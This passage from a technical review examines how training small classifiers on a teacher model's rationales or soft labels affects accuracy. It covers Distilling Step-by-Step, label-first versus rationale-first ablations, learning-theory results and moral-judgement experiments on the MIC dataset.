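In rationale-first training, the rationale usually largely determines the label, so extra loss weight on the label token changes little. For example, once the student has generated the statement that people "lose sleep they cannot get back", the label "Wrong" is nearly certain. The weight matters more in label-first and multi-task training, where the student has to predict the label before generating any other text.

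Developers have adjusted the weights in both directions. *BRIDGE* (2025) keeps the rationale-first order but multiplies the answer's part of the loss by an adjustable factor. *Resource-Limited Joint Multimodal Sentiment Reasoning and Classification via Chain-of-Thought Enhancement and Distillation* (2025), which classifies the sentiment of posts that combine text and images, favors the rationale, with a weight of 0.8 against 0.2 for the label. It argues that writing reasons is much harder than choosing among three sentiments, and that the final label loss hardly changed with the weights. On one dataset, the final rationale loss differed about fourfold between a weight of 0.8 and a weight of 0.2. The weights also differ fourfold, so if the reported losses include them, the student may have learned the rationales equally well either way.

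The weights can also vary by item. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) computes the rationale loss and the answer loss for each example and, after some initial training, gives more weight to examples whose rationale and answer fit together. It treats a high rationale loss as a sign of noisy reasoning. This is risky for moral items, because a rationale that makes an unusual but sound point may also be hard for the student to predict. The most drastic adjustment is to leave the reasoning tokens out of the loss.

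Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models*, use the weights to deal with teacher errors. Their loss for an item with human label $y$ and teacher label $\hat{y}$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}},$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the teacher got the item right and 0 otherwise. They average each part over its own tokens and set $\lambda$ to 1 so that label and rationale count equally. An item the teacher gets wrong loses its rationale but keeps its label. In the MIC example, the student would train on all 23,500 labels but only 10,950 rationales, so a comparison with label training could use every item.

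Zhang and colleagues print example responses that give the label, "yes", before the rationale, so a student can write the label first and still train with multi-task weights. Adding rationales to human labels raised the accuracy of their student, a 3-billion-parameter T5-type model, by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on three test sets of roughly 1,000 statements each.

### Distilling Step-by-Step

The multi-task loss comes from *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, the field's founding controlled comparison. Hsieh and colleagues used PaLM with 540 billion parameters as the teacher and gave it about ten worked examples per task. The students were T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. T5 is an earlier Google family that maps an input text to an output text.

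One baseline trained the student on human labels. The other, meant for developers who have only unlabelled items, trained it on labels PaLM predicted. Each baseline had a matching multi-task student that learned from the same kind of labels plus PaLM's rationales, so label quality did not differ within a comparison.

Two of the four datasets, e-SNLI and ANLI, ask whether one statement follows from another, and people wrote the ANLI items specifically to mislead models. The other two are CommonsenseQA and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. With all the training data and human labels, the smallest student reached the following accuracy in per cent:

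| Dataset | Training items | Labels only | Rationale-first, one sequence | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 88.38 | 88.88 | 89.51 |
| ANLI | 16,946 | 43.58 | 43.50 | 49.58 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8,766 | 62.19 | 61.37 | 63.29 |
| SVAMP | 720 | 62.63 | 63.00 | 65.50 |

Multi-task training scored higher on all four datasets, but only the gain on ANLI is large. The SVAMP test set has 200 problems, so an advantage of 2.9 points is about six problems, and the advantage on CommonsenseQA is about 13 questions out of 1,221. The figures are averages over four training runs, which reduces the effect of variation between runs but not the uncertainty due to the size of the test sets. On ANLI, which has three possible answers, the label-trained student was only ten points above guessing, so it had plenty of room to improve.

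The better-known result is that training with rationales can take less data. Hsieh and colleagues trained the smallest student on shrinking fractions of each dataset to find how much data it needed with rationales to beat training with labels on the full dataset. It needed 12.5% of e-SNLI (about 68,700 items) and 25% of ANLI (about 4,200 items). The savings were much smaller on CommonsenseQA, where it needed 75%, and SVAMP, where it needed 80%. The pattern was similar when PaLM supplied the labels. At the e-SNLI figures, a developer who pays people to label items would save a good deal of money but would still need about 68,700 rationales from the teacher.

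The students also outperformed their teacher, PaLM. With human labels, the 220-million-parameter student overtook it on e-SNLI, the 770-million one on ANLI and SVAMP, and the 11-billion one on CommonsenseQA. On e-SNLI, the smallest student needed only 0.1% of the training data, about 550 items, to do so. These results are less surprising given that PaLM had about ten examples in its prompt and no training on the task. Without human labels, the 11-billion-parameter student beat PaLM on three datasets but fell short on SVAMP. Adding unlabelled problems from a similar collection of 2,305 brought it level with PaLM on SVAMP, while the student trained on PaLM's labels alone remained behind.

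Rationales from GPT-NeoX, a weaker teacher with 20 billion parameters, still helped the smallest student on ANLI. The student scored 48.15%, and its gain was about three quarters of what it gained from PaLM's rationales. On SVAMP, GPT-NeoX's rationales produced almost no gain.

The middle column of results is the ablation, an experiment that changes part of the method to see how much that part contributes. Training on one sequence, with the rationale before the label, did worse than label training on ANLI and CommonsenseQA, and always did worse than multi-task training. The label's greater weight in multi-task training may explain the gap, but the single-sequence student also had to write a rationale at test time, with only 220 million parameters, and then base its answer on it. Isolating the weight's effect would require comparing two label-first students that differ only in how much the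 label counts. The ablation supports multi-task training as a whole, at least for very small models.

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* shows that rationales can help a small classifier that never writes them at test time. It offers no direct evidence about moral judgement, because none of its four tasks is a moral one. Its models are also dated. PaLM is from 2022 and T5 is older, and current small models start from far better pretraining.

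*Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* applies the idea to newer students, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher. Each student has two output layers on a shared model. One turns the model's internal state at the end of the input into a score for each label. The other, used only in training, predicts the input, rationale and label token by token. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two layers' losses, with equal weights for three of the four students.

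Training classifiers on rationales as well as labels, rather than labels alone, raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on seven language-understanding tasks from 86.29 to 87.52 and Llama 3.2 3B's from 77.34 to 81.57. More than half of the 3B model's average gain came from one task about causes and effects, where its score rose from 72.2 to 89.2. Each figure comes from one training run, so gains of about a point are weak evidence. With the extra token-prediction loss but no rationales, the 8B model scored 85.99, slightly below ordinary label training, so practice at predicting text was not enough to explain the improvement.

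### Training on the teacher's probabilities

When Hsieh and colleagues trained students on PaLM's labels, they used only the answer PaLM chose. A teacher that gives "Wrong" a probability of 0.98 and one that gives it 0.55 would produce the same label. A soft label keeps the teacher's probability for each possible answer. Like a rationale, it carries more information than a bare label, but it adds no text for the student to generate.

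Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explain the appeal with an image classifier. It may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance of its being a carrot. The ratios between wrong answers therefore tell a student which things resemble one another. Because such small numbers hardly affect the loss, Hinton and colleagues soften them with a temperature $T$:

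$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $z_k$ is the teacher's raw score for answer $k$. If the probabilities at $T = 1$ are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, then at $T = 2$ they are about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's softened probabilities. The smaller network had no other protection against memorising its training data, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of soft labels somewhat. In a second test, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected a single parameter, using the test set to choose its value, the network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the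 probability of being a 3 that the large network assigned to other digits.

Moral labels offer less of this. With ten digits there are nine wrong answers to compare, but with "Wrong" and "Acceptable" there is just one, and the soft label comes down to a single number for the teacher's confidence. That number can still change what the student learns. Suppose the teacher gives "Wrong" 0.6 and "Acceptable" 0.4, and the human label is "Wrong". Under label training, the loss keeps falling as the student's probability for "Wrong" approaches 1. A soft-label loss is lowest at 0.6. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, combine the two:

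$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log p_\theta(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_\theta(k \mid x)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.3.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. In the example, this loss is lowest when the student gives "Wrong" a probability of $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$.

GLiDE, a family of classifiers with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters, uses the teacher's reasoning in training without showing it to the student. The teacher writes out its reasoning for a question, and the researchers record the probabilities it then gives to the possible answers. If the teacher was at least 80% confident before reasoning, they keep its original probabilities. Otherwise they average the probabilities from before and after reasoning, so an answer that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 gets a target of 0.75. This means reasoning cannot correct a mistake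 the teacher was already confident about, although the loss also includes the human label, which pushes the student away from the mistake.

The 27-billion-parameter version led a public leaderboard of 225 such models in October 2026, but the evidence that soft labels were responsible is weak. In a test with 125,000 examples, accuracy was 88.38% with labels alone and 89.16% with soft labels, which Allahyar and colleagues consider within the normal variation between training runs. Smaller versions improved more after a final round of training to match the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities, by 2.4 points at 0.8 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 2 billion. Some of that improvement may come from the additional training itself.

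The model's confidence is also unusually accurate. Just over half of its answers had a confidence above 0.9, and 97.4% of those were correct. A moderation service could act on these answers and send the rest to a person. Allahyar and colleagues plausibly credit the soft labels for this accuracy, but their comparison of soft and ordinary labels does not measure how accurate the model's confidence is.

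Reasoning can make a teacher's probabilities less informative. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), models that grade text often concentrate their probability on one score after reasoning in writing, and removing the reasoning often made their grades more accurate. This makes sense because a teacher that has just argued for "Wrong" will rarely give "Acceptable" much probability. The probability after one rationale measures how well the verdict fits that rationale. To estimate the teacher's confidence about the item itself, a developer can sample several rationales and count the verdicts. If 18 out of 30 end in "Wrong", the soft label for "Wrong" is 0.6.

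Counting verdicts also works when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons why most rationale training uses only the teacher's text. Companies often hide their models' probabilities, and models from different families divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token. The mismatch is a smaller problem for a classifier, which needs probabilities for just a few labels. *FedDetox* (2026) trains a small detector of harmful text on label probabilities from Llama Guard 3, an openly available guard model. The teacher sometimes misses unsafe text, so the loss also includes the true labels.

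Soft labels and rationales can also work together. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (Do, Doddipatla and Knill, 2025) trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in texts with or without rationales. On 27 difficult reasoning tasks, a Qwen student with 1.8 billion parameters averaged 17.77% before training, 23.10% after training without rationales, and 24.44% after training with them.

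The last difference is small, and Do and colleagues report scores for the best of the versions they saved during training, which can inflate results. Some scores also seem to reflect the format of the student's answers. On a yes-or-no task about how people judge causes, the student scored 3.2% without rationales and 9.1% with them. Guessing would score about 50%, so the student must often have failed to give a yes or no that the scoring program could recognise.

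For contested moral items, the probabilities can come from human annotators. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that where annotators disagreed, models trained on the full spread of their answers reproduced that spread, while models trained on a single label per item settled on one answer. With soft labels, a developer could use the MIC samples that Liu and colleagues left out because the annotators disagreed. A reply that two annotators accepted and one rejected would get a target of 0.67 for acceptance. However, the split may only reflect the different rules that the annotators wrote. The soft label leaves out those rules, which a rationale could supply.

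## What the student takes from a rationale

Hsieh and colleagues showed with multi-task training that learning from rationales can improve a student's labels even if the student never writes a rationale when labeling new items. There are three main explanations for the gain. The student may learn to reason through an item in writing and base its label on that reasoning. It may benefit from extra computation, because each token it writes before the label gives the network another pass over the item, regardless of the token's content. Or the rationale may be a richer training signal that teaches the student what to look for, so it becomes better at answering immediately.

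These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Does the student have to write before answering? | Does the content of the text matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reasoning | yes | yes |
| Extra computation | yes | no |
| Richer training signal | no | yes |

The answer affects the running cost, because only a richer training signal would let a developer deploy a student that gives the label alone.

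### Reasons before and after the label

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) compared the explanations directly. Their teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and their students were the largest GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, which have between one and three billion. They used the same three tests as Li and colleagues: CommonsenseQA; OpenBookQA, on elementary science; and QuaRel, on comparisons between physical quantities. One QuaRel question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster, and the teacher's rationale is that bodybuilders are usually stronger.

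The table gives GPT-2's accuracy in per cent for the main versions of the training text:

| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Rationale, then label | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Scrambled rationale, then label | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| Label, then scrambled rationale | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
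| Label, then 15 key tokens | 71.3 | 74.9 | 71.3 |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 63.8 | 60.0 | 59.9 |

Label-first training came out ahead for every student on every test. Across the nine combinations of student and test, it beat label training by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 5.0 for rationale-first training. Some of the leads are tiny, such as GPT-2's half-point advantage on OpenBookQA, which is about three questions out of 500. The label-training baseline is probably not weak, since GPT-2's label-trained scores are within 0.2 points of those that Li and colleagues got from OPT, a model of similar size.

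A label-first student answers before it gives reasons, so its gain must come from the training signal, not from reasoning at test time or extra computation.

It is less clear that reasoning first is worse. Wadhwa and colleagues showed the teacher the correct answer, and their worked examples all begin with "The answer is" followed by the letter of the correct option. A student that copies this pattern gives its answer in the first few words of the rationale and the justification afterward. Both orders therefore put the answer before the reasons, so the experiment never tested a student that reasons before answering. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this, because their teacher wrote its rationales without seeing the label. With one rationale per item, their rationale-first student did about as well on QuaRel as GPT-2 trained label-first, but it did worse than label training on OpenBookQA.

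Wadhwa and colleagues also used a tool that shows, at each layer of GPT-2, the answer the model would give if it stopped there. They used only questions that all three versions got right. In 80% of these, the label-first version gave the correct label a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 of 48. The rationale-first version reached that level at layer 39 and the label-trained one at layer 44. This fits the idea that rationales help the student recognise early on what matters in a question, but it doesn't explain why the models differ.

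Students trained to reason first seem to use some of what they write. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, a 2026 audit of students trained on medical reasoning, cut off each student's reasoning at different points and measured the probability of the option it would finally choose. After distillation, that probability before any reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and its lowest value along the way fell from 0.69 to 0.49. If the students were only writing reasoning to justify an answer they had already picked, training should have raised these figures. Still, a probability of 0.64 among four options means that the student usually leans towards its final answer before it starts reasoning.

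### Scrambled, masked and empty text

Putting the words of the rationales in random order lowered label-first students' scores by 1.2 points on average, compared with a total gain of 8.3 from rationales. The loss was small but appeared in all nine combinations, so word order may contribute a little to the gain but cannot be its main source. If these students were learning to reason from the rationales, scrambling the words should have removed the benefit.

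Scrambling the training rationales sharply lowered the accuracy of the rationale-first students. GPT-2 fell to 34.6% on CommonsenseQA, and all three students fell below the 50% that guessing between the two options would score on QuaRel, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. A student that has learned to produce scrambled text has to base its label on that text. The result therefore shows how much a rationale-first student depends on its own text, but it is little evidence of how much reasoning the student learned from coherent text.

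The masking experiment replaced between 10% and 90% of the rationale's tokens with a placeholder. Masking up to about 20% did not lower accuracy much, whether the rationale came before or after the label. Beyond 40%, rationale-first accuracy fell quickly, and at 60% it was below that of label training. Rationale-first students trained on heavily masked rationales often wrote placeholders until they reached the length limit. Label-first students kept some advantage over label training until more than 60% of the tokens were masked, and then dropped to its level. They never fell far below it, because the masked text came after the answer.

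Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether a rationale placed before the label helps by giving the model extra computation. They replaced the rationale with a fixed number of meaningless tokens. GPT-2 improved, sometimes substantially, with up to about 11 of these tokens, but more brought no further benefit and eventually lowered accuracy. No number of them matched real rationales, so extra computation explains at most part of the gain from putting the rationale first.

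A longer training target might help regardless of its content. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of classifiers that screen prompts for safety, points out that earlier work put the filler before the label and lacked matching controls for label-first training. It proposes two controls: an empty sentence of the same length after the label, and a reason borrowed from another item. Two existing tests come close to the first control, and neither showed a gain. One used a label-first target that was 90% placeholders, which is useful evidence about length because the target was as long as the original. The other used fifteen words chosen only for their similarity to the label. The borrowed reason is the more informative control, because a reason taken from another item with the same label would show whether the student needs facts about this item or only the kind of reason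 people give for that label.

### The words that carry the gain

The rationales averaged 36.3 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues found the 15 tokens in each rationale that most affected the label, using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token contributes to a model's output. For the baseball question, these included "more", "strength", "throw" and "faster". Students trained on the label followed by these tokens did about a point better on average than students trained on the full rationale, and scrambling the 15 tokens made little difference to their performance.

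Crowdworkers were worse than the gradient method at choosing useful words from the rationales. They picked up to 15 words per rationale for about 2,000 QuaRel items and missed 41% of the tokens that the gradient method chose. GPT-2 reached 67.1% with their selections, compared with 71.3% with the gradient method's. Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B gained less than two points over label training from the crowdworkers' selections.

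The last row of the GPT-2 table tests whether any words related to the answer would be enough. For each item, the researchers took the 15 words closest to the correct answer in Word2Vec, an older system that places words near each other if they occur in similar contexts. Accuracy stayed close to that of label training for all three students. Words near "bodybuilder" don't connect it to the question the way "strength" and "throw" do. The useful part of a rationale, at least on these tests, seems to be a handful of words that link the item to its label.

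There may be other ways to get the same gain. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to answer and then justify the answer, with the answer tokens left out of the loss. It suggests that part of the benefit comes from the instruction itself, because a model told to justify its answer may answer differently. Wadhwa and colleagues do not separate that effect from the effect of the rationale's content, but it is unlikely to explain their results because the similar-words control failed.

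### A weaker replication on video

Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, also found that training worked best with the label before the rationale. Their student was a 2-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about film clips. They trained it on about 900 questions it had been unsure about, with rationales of at most 20 tokens from a teacher twice its size. The student scored 30.3% before training, 36.3% after training on labels and 38.3% after training on answers followed by rationales. With unrelated text of similar length in place of the rationales, it scored 28.0%, which is further evidence that length alone does not explain the gain. The researchers say that putting rationales first lowered performance and biased the student towards the last option, but they give no score for that version.

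These numbers deserve caution because they follow a pattern that separate test runs would hardly ever produce. The study selected training questions at random, by difficulty, or by how close the student's top two answers were. With label training, the overall score and all five category scores for selection by difficulty each equal the average of the other two methods' scores, to within rounding. Adding rationales raises all six by exactly 1.50 points. Unless somebody reproduces these results, they add little to those of Wadhwa and colleagues.

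### Arithmetic gives a different answer

Writing out the steps matters a great deal in arithmetic. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, trained models on about 386,000 word problems. In one, 30% of a company's 600 employees got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the task is to find how many got neither. The written steps used for training are bare equations, with the results 180, 60, 240 and finally 360.

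They also tested hidden states as a substitute for written steps. The model feeds its own internal state back in as input at several positions before it answers, which gives it extra computation without any words. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Training | Arithmetic, Llama 3.2 1B | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 33.0 | 18.7 | 78.6 |
| Hidden states, trained on answers only | 33.8 | 18.3 | 78.6 |
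| Written steps, then the answer | 60.2 | 43.1 | 80.8 |
| Hidden states, trained with the help of written steps | not tested | 31.2 | 97.4 |

Extra computation alone did not help here. Chen, Leong and colleagues found that the training signal from the answer reached the first hidden state but faded at the later ones, so the model never learned to use them. In the last row, the model began with written steps, and training replaced them with hidden states one at a time. On arithmetic, this recovered about half of the gap between answers only and written steps. A version that also had to reconstruct each step from its hidden states reached 39.1%, recovering more than four fifths of the gap. The model evidently learned what to compute from the steps, but it also needed room to compute it before answering.

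Having the steps in the training data was not enough. Every GPT-2 model in this comparison started from a version already trained on the full written solutions for 11 passes. The answers-only model still reached just 18.7%, although its later training may have erased some of what it had learned. The study did not train a student to give the answer before the steps, so it doesn't directly test whether steps placed after the answer would help.

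The arithmetic and commonsense results are compatible if the tasks need different things. In the employee problem, the answer depends on 240, which depends on 180 and 60. Schematically,

$$y = f_T(\dots f_2(f_1(x))\dots),$$

where each function needs the output of the one before. A language model has a fixed number of layers and can therefore do only so many steps in sequence before its first token. Once it has written "180", it can read that result back and doesn't have to hold everything internally.

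The baseball question has a different structure, closer to

$$y = \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x) > 0\Big],$$

where each $\phi_j$ is a feature of the item, such as who is stronger, and $w_j$ is its weight. The model can detect the features in parallel and combine them once. Its difficulty lies in learning which ones matter. A rationale names them, which would explain why a few scrambled words worked as well as a full argument. The logic puzzles are a warning against drawing the line by subject, since they require several deductions and yet written steps added only about two points.

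### What learning theory proves

Most of the theory concerns tasks like the employee problem, where the steps produce the answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models these tasks with a fixed rule that reads a string of tokens and outputs the next one. Applying the rule $T$ times gives a chain, and the last token is the answer. One learner trains on whole chains and another only on questions and answers, but both are tested only on the answer.

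Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, worked out how many examples each learner needs. They assume that the rule comes from a set with finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that rules in the set can label in every possible way. To get an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, a learner that sees the chains needs at most

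$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. The constant $c$ depends on the set of rules but not on $T$, so longer chains don't require more examples. Without the chains, the number can grow with $T$ at almost any rate, from not at all to in direct proportion. Steps can therefore save a lot of data on one task and very little on another.

Rationales can also save computing time. Suppose each step outputs 1 when a weighted sum of recent tokens reaches a threshold. A moderate number of final answers is enough in principle to determine the rule, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no fast algorithm can find it from those answers alone. If the training data includes the intermediate steps, each step becomes a solved example, and a standard optimisation method can find a rule that fits them all. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single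 Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore describes the main benefit of training on steps as computational.

The theory closest to label-first training comes from Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*. It doesn't require the answer to follow from the rationale, only that each item comes with both. Imagine a candidate student that gives the wrong label on 5% of items. A single labelled item exposes it with probability 0.05, so about 90 items are needed to bring its chance of going undetected below 1%. Suppose that its rationale or label would be wrong on half of all items. Then seven items with rationales are enough, since $0.5^7 \approx 0.008$. In general, for a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates, the number of items that suffices is

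$$m = \frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}, \qquad I(\varepsilon) = \min_{h}\,\big(-\log P[h \text{ matches both rationale and label}]\big),$$

where the minimum covers candidates whose labels are wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of items. For labels alone, $\varepsilon$ takes the place of $I(\varepsilon)$. Since $I(\varepsilon)$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon$, rationales can't hurt under these assumptions. They also can't help if they vary independently of the labels.

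In simulations, the benefit depended heavily on the task. For small machines that read a string of symbols and move between states, showing the sequence of states cut the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly 600. For repeated threshold rules, the factor was about five. Most of the information about the machines came from the early part of the sequence, which loosely resembles the finding that 15 tokens can replace a whole rationale.

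The guarantee no longer holds if no candidate can reproduce the rationales. Altabaa and colleagues give an example in which one candidate gets every label right but every candidate gets every rationale wrong. Rationale training then has no basis for preferring that candidate, while label training would find it. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) identifies the same weakness for learners that receive items one at a time. A small student may well be unable to reproduce its teacher's rationales when the teacher writes long and varied prose.

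Varied steps can be a problem even when they are all correct. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, studied chains from several sources that reach the same answers through different steps. Even two sources can make learning computationally hard again, including when each chain is labeled with its source. A small, well-filtered set from one source can remove the difficulty when a much larger mixture does not. These are worst-case results, but in practice Li and colleagues trained better students on two of three tests by using many different rationales per item.

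A student that writes its reasons may also have to write longer chains of reasoning than it saw in training. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analysed this in a simplified model that learns to solve regression problems by repeated small corrections. If each problem has 100 unknowns and 200 data points, and the training chains show two corrections each, the model needs more than about 100 problems to learn the right procedure and continue it beyond the second correction. With five corrections each, it needs about 25. With fewer problems, its errors can grow with every further step. When each problem has few data points, adding training steps can worsen the results before improving them.

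Moral rationales violate most of the theorems' assumptions about reasoning chains. A teacher samples its wording at random and can give several good reasons for one verdict. If the teacher has seen the label, it didn't derive the verdict from those reasons. The theorems explain why intermediate steps can help so much in arithmetic, but they provide no estimate of how much a moral rationale helps.

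### Which kind of task is moral judgement?

None of the experiments above used moral items, so for now the best evidence comes from the items themselves. Many resemble the baseball question. The verdict on the blender item depends on the noise, the hour and the people asleep, and a student can pick up all three at once. Earlier results showed that the wording of the action in Moral Stories often revealed the label, and that Delphi needed little of its training data. Both results would be surprising if the verdicts depended on long derivations. The way researchers build the datasets also makes long derivations less likely to be needed, because items on which all annotators agree are likely to have one obvious decisive feature.

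Some items need more structure. Delphi's verdicts on killing a bear showed that the purpose of an act can reverse the judgement. In the car item, the answer depends on who crashed into whom, and a scrambled rationale containing "coworker", "speaker", "damage" and "pay" doesn't show which of the two should pay. Scrambling may therefore do more harm here than it did on QuaRel, although the student still reads the situation itself in the right order.

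Even so, these items involve two or three considerations and no intermediate result for the student to calculate. The employee problem is more like cases that ask the student to divide a cost fairly or apply an unfamiliar rule with several exceptions. The questions in Liu and colleagues' questionnaire also seem to form a chain, since they build on one another. It is an open question whether a student needs to follow that chain or only to learn that consequences and fairness matter.

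An experiment could test what the student takes from a rationale by training three copies of one student on a single set of moral rationales that don't announce the verdict at the start. One copy would train rationale-first, one label-first, and one label-first with the rationales' words scrambled. If all three did equally well, the rationales would mainly be pointing out features. If the rationale-first copy did clearly better, the written reasoning would be contributing to its performance. Without such a test, label-first or multi-task training is the better default for short, uncontroversial items because it takes less compute to run. Rationale-first training is worth the extra compute only where it beats them on the developer's own items, which seems most promising for long cases with explicit rules.

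## Accuracy on moral judgement

Liu and colleagues ran what is still the most direct test on moral items, and designed their questionnaire for it. They trained three small models on MIC, some on labels and some on rationales from DeepSeek, and measured how often each student gave the annotators' verdict. Students trained on labels did so 15 to 50% of the time, compared with 69 to 77% for students trained on answers to the questionnaire. The apparent benefit of rationales is larger here than for commonsense questions or arithmetic, but much of the difference probably comes from a fault in the label training.

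### Five versions of the training text

The students were Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Mistral 7B v0.3. Each trained on 5,000, 10,000 or all 23,500 of the items on which the annotators agreed. The student has to answer "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" about a chatbot's reply. Liu and colleagues compared five versions of the training text:

- labels alone;
- labels, with the annotated moral foundations added to the input;
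- generic rationales, for which the teacher saw the verdict and explained it "step-by-step" in whatever way it liked;
- structured rationales, made of answers to the questionnaire, with the annotated foundations added to the input;
- structured rationales for which the student has to work out the foundations itself.

The questionnaire's four steps cover the action, its consequence, the moral foundations involved and the reply's attitude to the action. If a reply recommends brushing your teeth with laundry detergent, the likely consequence is injury, which violates care. The reply favours the action, so the verdict is "disagree". A reply that warned against detergent would share the first three steps but should get the opposite verdict. Liu and colleagues also have the teacher write down why each step follows from the last, because people usually leave that out. For example, someone who objects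 to encouraging war rarely adds that wars kill civilians.

The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Student | Items | Labels | Labels, foundations given | Generic rationales | Structured, foundations given | Structured, foundations inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 5,000 | 15.1 | 8.0 | 62.9 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Llama 1B | 10,000 | 49.8 | 33.5 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| Llama 1B | 23,500 | 17.9 | 31.8 | 64.1 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
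| Llama 3B | 5,000 | 16.0 | 30.4 | 63.5 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3B | 10,000 | 20.5 | 25.2 | 65.3 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3B | 23,500 | 24.9 | 39.0 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 76.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 5,000 | 41.8 | 36.6 | 63.7 | 70.4 | 69.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 10,000 | 43.8 | 43.4 | 62.8 | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23,500 | 48.6 | 35.8 | 64.4 | 69.6 | 70.4 |

### Label scores below chance

Random guessing would score about 33%, and always giving the most common verdict would do at least as well. Half of the 18 scores for label-trained students are below chance, and one is 8.0%. Difficulty alone can't explain this, since a student that can't do the task should still score around chance. To score 8%, it has to give answers that the scoring program doesn't accept, or keep choosing a verdict that is rarely correct.

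Other signs point to a fault. Liu and colleagues ran each version three times and reported the best run, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the results. The smallest student's score rises from 15.1% to 49.8%, then falls to 17.9%, as its training set grows. Adding the true foundations to the input leaves the average for label training at about 31%. The label-trained students also became much worse than the rationale-trained ones at predicting Wikipedia text, which suggests that label training damaged abilities the models already had.

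Liu and colleagues interpret the damage differently. A sentence may imply a moral judgement that its words don't state, and they argue that labels give a model no way to get from the words to the judgement. On this view, the model loses language ability because the training text makes little sense to it. That might explain why a student trained on labels does poorly, but not why it does worse than guessing. All versions used the same number of passes over the data, and settings that suit a long rationale may be wrong for a one-word verdict.

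The study doesn't report the students' accuracy before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether label training made them worse or just failed to help. A count of answers that were not valid verdicts would resolve much of this uncertainty. Without it, the 41-point gap between labels and structured rationales is not a usable estimate of what rationales add.

### What the questionnaire adds

The comparison between generic and structured rationales is more trustworthy. Both use the same items and the same teacher, which was given the verdict each time, and neither set of students shows signs of failed training. The structured version that infers the foundations beats the generic one in all nine rows, by 5.7 to 11.5 points and by 8 on average. Each score is probably a little too high, because it is the best of three runs on the development set, but that is unlikely to produce such a consistent lead.

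The unfair advantage of receiving the true foundations at test time doesn't explain the structured students' lead, because the students that had to infer them averaged 72.3%, compared with 71.8% for those that received them. The training text is a more serious concern. The teacher saw the annotated foundations when it answered the questionnaire, but the generic prompt for verdicts left them out. The structured students therefore learned from additional human annotations as well as from better-organised reasons. They also had definitions of the six foundations in their input.

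In one experiment, Liu and colleagues let a student finish its inference, replaced the foundations it had named with the annotated ones, and then asked for the verdict. Accuracy rose consistently, so the verdict depends at least partly on the foundations the student writes, and some of its errors come from naming the wrong ones.

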